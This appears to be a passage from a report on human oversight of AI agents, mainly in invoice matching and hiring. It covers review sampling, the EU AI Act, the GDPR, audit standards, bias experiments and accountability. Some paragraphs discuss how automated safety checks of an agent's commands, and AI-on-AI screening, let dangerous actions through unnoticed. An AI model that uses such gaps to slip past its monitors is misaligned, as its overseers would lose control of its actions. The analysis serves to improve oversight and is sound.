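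Software can also check every suggestion and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose a check flags 80% of the wrong matches and 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 matches, 50 of them wrong, Tomas receives 40 wrong matches and about 48 correct ones. If he catches his usual 60% of the errors he reviews, 26 wrong matches take effect (10 that the check missed and 16 that he missed), compared with 20 if he reviews everything.

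Tomas therefore lets six more errors through but does 88 reviews instead of 1,000. At the costs above, and ignoring the cost of the software, the first check is worthwhile if a wrong match costs less than about €200. It may do better than that, because nearly half the matches Tomas sees are now wrong, so he is less likely to stop looking.

The reviewer can't catch the ten errors that the software passed, because they never reach him. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) makes this point about a similar arrangement in which one AI system screens work for another. A company should therefore judge the arrangement by the errors in the final result, not by how well the reviewer handles the cases he sees.

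Showing people everything the check passes may not help much either. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers rejected about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check stopped, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it missed. Perhaps the missed commands were hard for both people and software to recognize as dangerous. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, but missing a dangerous command does not trigger this.

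A checker that reads the same records as the agent may also miss the same errors. Huang and Zhou cite a 2024 finding that language models couldn't reliably correct themselves without outside feedback, and another finding that checking with tools worked better than self-criticism. For the brackets, the tool could be a simple rule that compares the delivery address with the plant on the order.

AI reviewers seem able to judge when checking is worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports 540 sessions in which Claude reviewed drafts by an AI. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when the stated error rate was above 4.5%. In almost every session, Claude checked either everything or nothing, and it switched from one to the other near that rate. When it checked, it found every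 planted error. This would be harder in an accounting department, because nobody can tell the checker the true error rate and some errors don't show up in the records it looks at.

### Random samples of the rest

Each of these arrangements leaves some suggestions that nobody examines. The US government's property agency once proposed to check only the utility bills that exceeded its own estimates. GAO's *GSA's Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices by Statistical Sampling* (1988) objected that the state of the other bills would be "totally unknown". A bill can be wrong and still be lower than expected. GAO suggested examining every bill that exceeded its estimate by more than, say, 5%, and randomly sampling the others, at the lowest rate for bills close to their estimates.

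Such a sample is mainly for measuring the error rate among unreviewed suggestions, so that the company notices when the agent gets worse. It will catch few errors. A 2% sample of 1,000 invoices contains 20 invoices, of which one is wrong on average, and it has a 98% chance of missing any particular €50,000 mistake.

Even if 200 randomly chosen matches contain no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. The person checking the sample may also miss errors. If 5% of the matches were wrong and Karin examined the sample the way she examines her queue, she would find errors in only 0.7% of all the sampled matches. Someone should therefore redo the sampled matches from scratch.

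### Acting first and correcting later

GAO did not object in principle to the property agency paying its utility bills before examining them. The suppliers were reputable and sent a bill every month, so the agency could recover an overcharge from the next one. GAO accepted this even for large bills, because being able to recover the money mattered more than the amount.

A company can give people a period in which to reverse what an agent has done. This works if people notice errors within that period. Two days may be enough for a supplier to complain about a missing payment, but not for anyone to notice a charge to the wrong plant.

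A time limit can also apply before the agent acts. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the documentation for a platform used with industrial equipment, recommends letting agents take low-risk, easily corrected actions on their own. For riskier but reversible changes, the agent asks a person and waits. If nobody replies in time, it follows the default the company set. If that default is to go ahead, the agent could make a change without anyone having read the request.

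### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

When SAP's software hides its weakest proposals, it may also change how accountants treat the ones they still see. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment on this effect. Its 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. For about half of the participants, the AI replied "No advice available" to two of the middle questions. These participants knew beforehand that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. The others always got advice.

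On the last two questions, everyone received advice. The researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts and everyone else clearly responded differently, although the drop among the others could be due to chance. The difference depended on people's opinion of their own skill, not their actual accuracy on the questions. Sometimes withholding advice helped the self-rated experts mostly by preventing a decline in their willingness to accept it when their first answer was wrong. That willingness fell over time among those who always got advice, but not among those who sometimes got none.

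Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to lower mental effort. The self-rated experts found the task less demanding when the AI was sometimes silent, presumably because they had fewer recommendations to compare with their own opinions. But the researchers estimate that lower effort explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Instead of silence, the comparison group received two recommendations to choose another good option, which may have annoyed people whose answer was already good. The researchers looked for signs of annoyance and found none.

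In the experiment, the AI always gave sound advice and withheld it at random, so the results can't show whether people became better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. If an experienced accountant accepts more of an agent's matches after it stops showing the doubtful ones, the accountant will reject fewer correct matches but may also approve more of the wrong ones that the agent was confident about. A company should measure how often reviewers reject correct suggestions and how often they approve wrong ones, both before and after it hides low-scoring suggestions. It should use a planted or rechecked sample and measure experienced and junior staff separately.

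## The reviewer's legal and organisational responsibility

The log records the name of the person who reviews each suggestion a company sends for approval. If an approval turns out to be wrong, a regulator, an auditor or a manager may ask what the reviewer did before approving it. EU laws on AI and data protection mostly concern decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, and hardly apply to Karin's invoices. But her approvals are part of the company's financial controls, which auditors test.

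### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses whether a person is creditworthy. An agent that ranks applicants in a personnel system would count as high-risk, but one that matches invoices to orders normally would not.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

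According to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, Article 26 requires deployers, the companies that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, but an amendment that year postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

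A company could meet most of these requirements without knowing what share of wrong suggestions its reviewers catch. The Act asks for awareness of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also criticises how the Act divides responsibility. The provider has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets and how much time they have for each one.

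Compliance is also hard to test. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer attended a course and has a "reject" button. To find out whether she stops wrong recommendations, someone has to give her some, and repeat the test when the agent or the workload changes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for making tests of human oversight compulsory. Its authors had found in an experiment that people didn't learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even over several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

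Article 14 prescribes a specific procedure only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

### When human involvement counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* sets out that if a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

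A company may avoid Article 22 of the GDPR altogether by putting a person in charge of the final decision, so courts have had to consider what that person contributes. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* concludes that a bank employee's involvement must rest on real reflection and not be a pretence. This is a commentator's reading, and the Court didn't say how good a review has to be.

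In another 2023 case, an appeal court in Amsterdam considered Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found no proof that their involvement was more than symbolic.

The most detailed recent guidance comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Under the draft in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement is meaningful if the reviewer:

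- assesses the decision before it takes effect
- can influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to change it
- has the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- considers the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer has to check every decision, because those that spot checks miss have no human involvement. The company should also record how the person took part. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, British law has become more permissive since February 2026. Companies may now generally automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards and let people challenge the result.

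The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. It concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions about applicants. Most had thought their tools only supported decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026). The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO didn't audit them, so the findings don't show how common the problem is.

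The ICO's criteria cover the reviewer's authority and attention, but not her accuracy. A reviewer who has full authority and reads every application would meet them even if she agreed with most of the wrong recommendations. Her involvement would also take the decision outside the rules on automated decisions, so a rejected applicant would lose the specific right to contest one. Applicants could therefore be worse off with an attentive but inaccurate reviewer than with openly automated decisions and a good appeals process.

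### What auditors ask about a review

Under US audit standards, auditors come closer to checking whether a review catches errors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States, covers management review controls in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013). In these controls, a manager compares recorded figures with expected ones and investigates significant differences. The alert warns that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that such a review works.

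The auditor also has to judge how precise the review is, meaning whether it would detect an error large enough to matter. The questions in this table come from the alert, and the examples apply them to the brackets charged to the wrong plant.

| Question about the review | A review that would probably miss the error | A review that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| How detailed are the figures? | The company's total spending on parts | Spending on each order at each plant |
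| How large must a difference be before anyone investigates? | €50,000 | €500 |
| How predictable are the expected figures? | The plant's purchases vary widely | The plant buys 500 brackets a month |
| Does the check address this kind of error? | It compares the amount with the order | It compares the plant on the order with the delivery address |
| How consistently does the review take place? | When the manager has time | Every month |

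Lowering the threshold to €1 wouldn't help a reviewer who looks only at the company's total, because moving a cost from one plant to the other leaves the total unchanged.

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing these controls, ranks the ways of testing them. From least to most evidence, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and repeating the control. The auditor must also establish that the reviewer has the authority and competence for the job. According to the alert, auditors can't infer that a control works from finding no errors in the accounts. By the same reasoning, a month without complaints is little evidence that Karin's approvals are sound.

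Repeating a few reviews can still give a misleading result. Suppose an auditor redoes 25 of the matches Karin approved, of which 4.5% are wrong on average. The chance of finding no errors is:

(1 − 0.045)²⁵ ≈ 32%

So the auditor would find nothing wrong almost one time in three, even though Karin misses 86% of the agent's errors. If the agent were wrong in only 1% of cases, that would happen about 80% of the time. A test with planted errors would show more about how well Karin catches them.

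Auditors also look for errors that could be material, meaning large enough to matter to people who rely on the company's accounts. A €2,000 charge to the wrong plant isn't material, so a review that misses it could pass the audit while both plants' managers work with wrong figures.

Newer guidance applies these ideas to AI. Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026) wrote *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* for COSO, an organisation sponsored by five US accounting and auditing bodies. They adapt COSO's widely used internal control framework to generative AI, including software that matches invoices to orders. They advise companies to validate an AI's outputs rather than accept them as fact by default. According to UWCISA (2026), a research centre at the University of Waterloo, their methods range from redoing all the AI's work in high-risk cases to checking samples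 where less is at stake.

Reviewing only a sample of decisions is acceptable for low-risk invoices but not for job applicants. In the view of the UK Information Commissioner's Office, a company that reviews one in twenty rejected applicants has made the other nineteen decisions automatically.

### Biased advice about equally good applicants

All these rules assume that a competent, attentive person will stop a bad recommendation. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and Caliskan, 2025) tested this assumption with biased hiring advice. In the experiment, led by University of Washington researchers, 528 people online chose applicants for 16 high- and low-status occupations across 1,526 hiring scenarios. Qualified applicants had equally good résumés, and names and memberships indicated whether an applicant was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

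Some scenarios came with no AI advice. In others, a simulated AI recommended applicants either without regard to race or with a moderate or severe preference for one group. Its biases either resembled those of real systems or reversed them. According to *BiasLab* (2026), Wilson and Caliskan had earlier found that language models screening résumés favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases.

Without AI, or with a neutral AI, people chose applicants from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Even some people who thought poorly of the advice followed its bias. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status first made people 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the usual stereotypes.

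The participants weren't making real hiring decisions. They were also choosing between equally good applicants, so it was reasonable to let the AI's opinion decide. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reviewers miss errors they could have seen in an individual case.

Case-by-case approval can also miss errors that appear only in a pattern of decisions. If an agent prefers a White applicant to an equally qualified Black one, a reviewer who sees only that pair can't know whether race played a part. If it prefers the White applicant in all ten such pairs, there is good reason to suspect bias, because an unbiased agent would do so only about once in a thousand times. But if ten managers each approve one of these choices, none of them sees the pattern. Someone has to compare outcomes across groups to find it, and approving individual suggestions doesn't require that comparison.

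### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory AI

In the European Commission Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel departments or banks in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

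The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. At random, 460 professionals got no advice, 474 got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 got advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

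The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how many points each applicant gained or lost for gender and nationality. Even so, these professionals followed the AI's advice as readily as those with the fair AI did.

| Advice | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
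| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias, because people often ignored both AIs. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still did harm by turning a preference for women into a preference for men, although the reviewers could see exactly where the bias came from.

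The much higher 90% figure in the American experiment isn't directly comparable, because the qualified applicants there were equally good and people had little besides the AI's advice to guide them. The European professionals saw differences in education, income and interview scores, and had just stated their own preferences.

The European experiment also gave people a reason to accept discrimination. The generic AI appeared more accurate than the fair one (91% against 85% in hiring), and most participants would have earned more by following either AI than they did by choosing for themselves. Paying reviewers for accuracy would not solve this problem, because the law can forbid a recommendation even if it is a good prediction. The 13 professionals who were interviewed put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

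Neither experiment supports relying on individual reviewers to remove bias. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias more than warning people about the generic one did, so the company should correct the system before anyone reviews its advice.

### A reference that nobody opened

An ordinary check can also miss an error that is easy to verify. In 2025, music publishers were suing Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, over its use of song lyrics. Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, gave the court a statement by an Anthropic data scientist that cited an academic article. The publishers' lawyer told the judge that the article did not exist.

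Reuters reported the firm's explanation in May 2025. The cited article was real. One of the firm's lawyers had asked Claude to format the reference, and Claude gave the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The firm told the court that "our manual citation check did not catch that error". The check also missed wording errors that Claude had introduced into other references.

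The judge later struck out the paragraph that relied on the article and said the error had damaged the credibility of the whole statement. The firm apologised and added more levels of review.

Opening the link would have shown the correct title and authors. The people who reviewed the references presumably checked that each one was complete and correctly formatted, just as a clerk might confirm that an invoice has an order attached without checking whether it is the right order. More levels of review will help only if someone opens the links.

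### Who takes the blame

Claude made the mistake, but a lawyer at the firm had to explain it to the court. Some researchers object to holding a person responsible for a failure they had little chance of preventing. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the person nearest an automated system takes the blame for its failures, which protects the system and its makers.

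One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts blamed the operators. Another example is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. The autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who seldom flew by hand at that altitude had to take over within seconds. Elish objects that focusing on people's mistakes, which she doesn't deny, hides how the system's design made those mistakes likely.

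Karin could easily be in this position. Her company chose a screen without the goods receipt and gave her two hundred invoices a day, but if she approves a match with the wrong plant's order, the log records only her name. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, and that requiring it lets agencies and software makers avoid responsibility for flawed systems. He would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

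The argument for naming an approver is that otherwise there may be nobody who has to answer for a decision. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this danger in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). So many people contribute to a computer system that each can blame somebody else, or they can all blame the computer. When the approver is named, the supplier or the auditor knows whom to ask. In the lawsuit, the court had an explanation within days because a particular firm had filed the statement and had to answer for it.

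The person accountable for a result doesn't have to be the one who clicked "approve". Emett and colleagues recommend that each AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to make changes and is accountable for the results. They warn that "assigning ownership without capability invites failure".

Elish's objection is strongest when a company holds people responsible for things they couldn't change. Karin can reasonably answer for whether she opened the receipt. Her manager should answer for giving her two hundred invoices a day, and the agent's owner for letting it choose between identical orders without a warning. To assign responsibility this way, the company has to record what the reviewer could see, how much time she had and what she decided.

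### Whether accountability improves decisions

Holding reviewers responsible might make them check more carefully, or just reject more suggestions. Some of the most direct evidence comes from an experiment on automation bias, published in 1998 by Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues, in which professional pilots flew a simulator with automated aids that sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

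Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a later experiment with students in 2000, with a clearer result. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed wrong advice less often. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, didn't have this benefit. A manager who asks Karin to explain late payments but never wrong ones could therefore expect her to approve payments faster but no more accurately.

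The students could check the automated aid against instruments that were always right, so extra checking was almost certain to reveal any error. The experiment is good evidence that accountability can make people check more, but weaker evidence that accountability helps when they don't know what to look for.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and found that it encourages careful, self-critical thought only under particular conditions. People need to know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose opinion they don't know, and who cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. People tend to say what that person wants to hear if they know what it is, and to defend a decision they have already made.

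Newer experiments with AI fit this pattern. In Almog's experiment, the freelancers worried about how relying on AI would look, and they accepted fewer AI suggestions but became no more selective. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who had to give the researchers their reasons did become more selective.

Legal liability can push reviewers towards agreeing with the AI. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 American adults acted as jurors in imaginary cases against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. When the abnormality was a brain bleed and no AI was used, 56% sided with the patient. The share was 73% when an AI had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too. The 50% was not reliably different from the result without AI.

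A radiologist who expects this has a reason to accept the AI's warnings even when she thinks they are mistaken. In another job, fear of blame could have the opposite effect. If Karin's manager punishes her only for wrong payments, she is safest rejecting anything slightly unusual, including many correct invoices.

Emett and colleagues recommend clear consequences for negligent oversight and performance goals that include accuracy, not just how much staff use the AI. For Karin, such goals should cover both kinds of mistake, measured on matches that somebody has redone from scratch. Her manager could also ask her to explain how she checked a few randomly chosen matches, including correct ones, without telling her in advance which ones.
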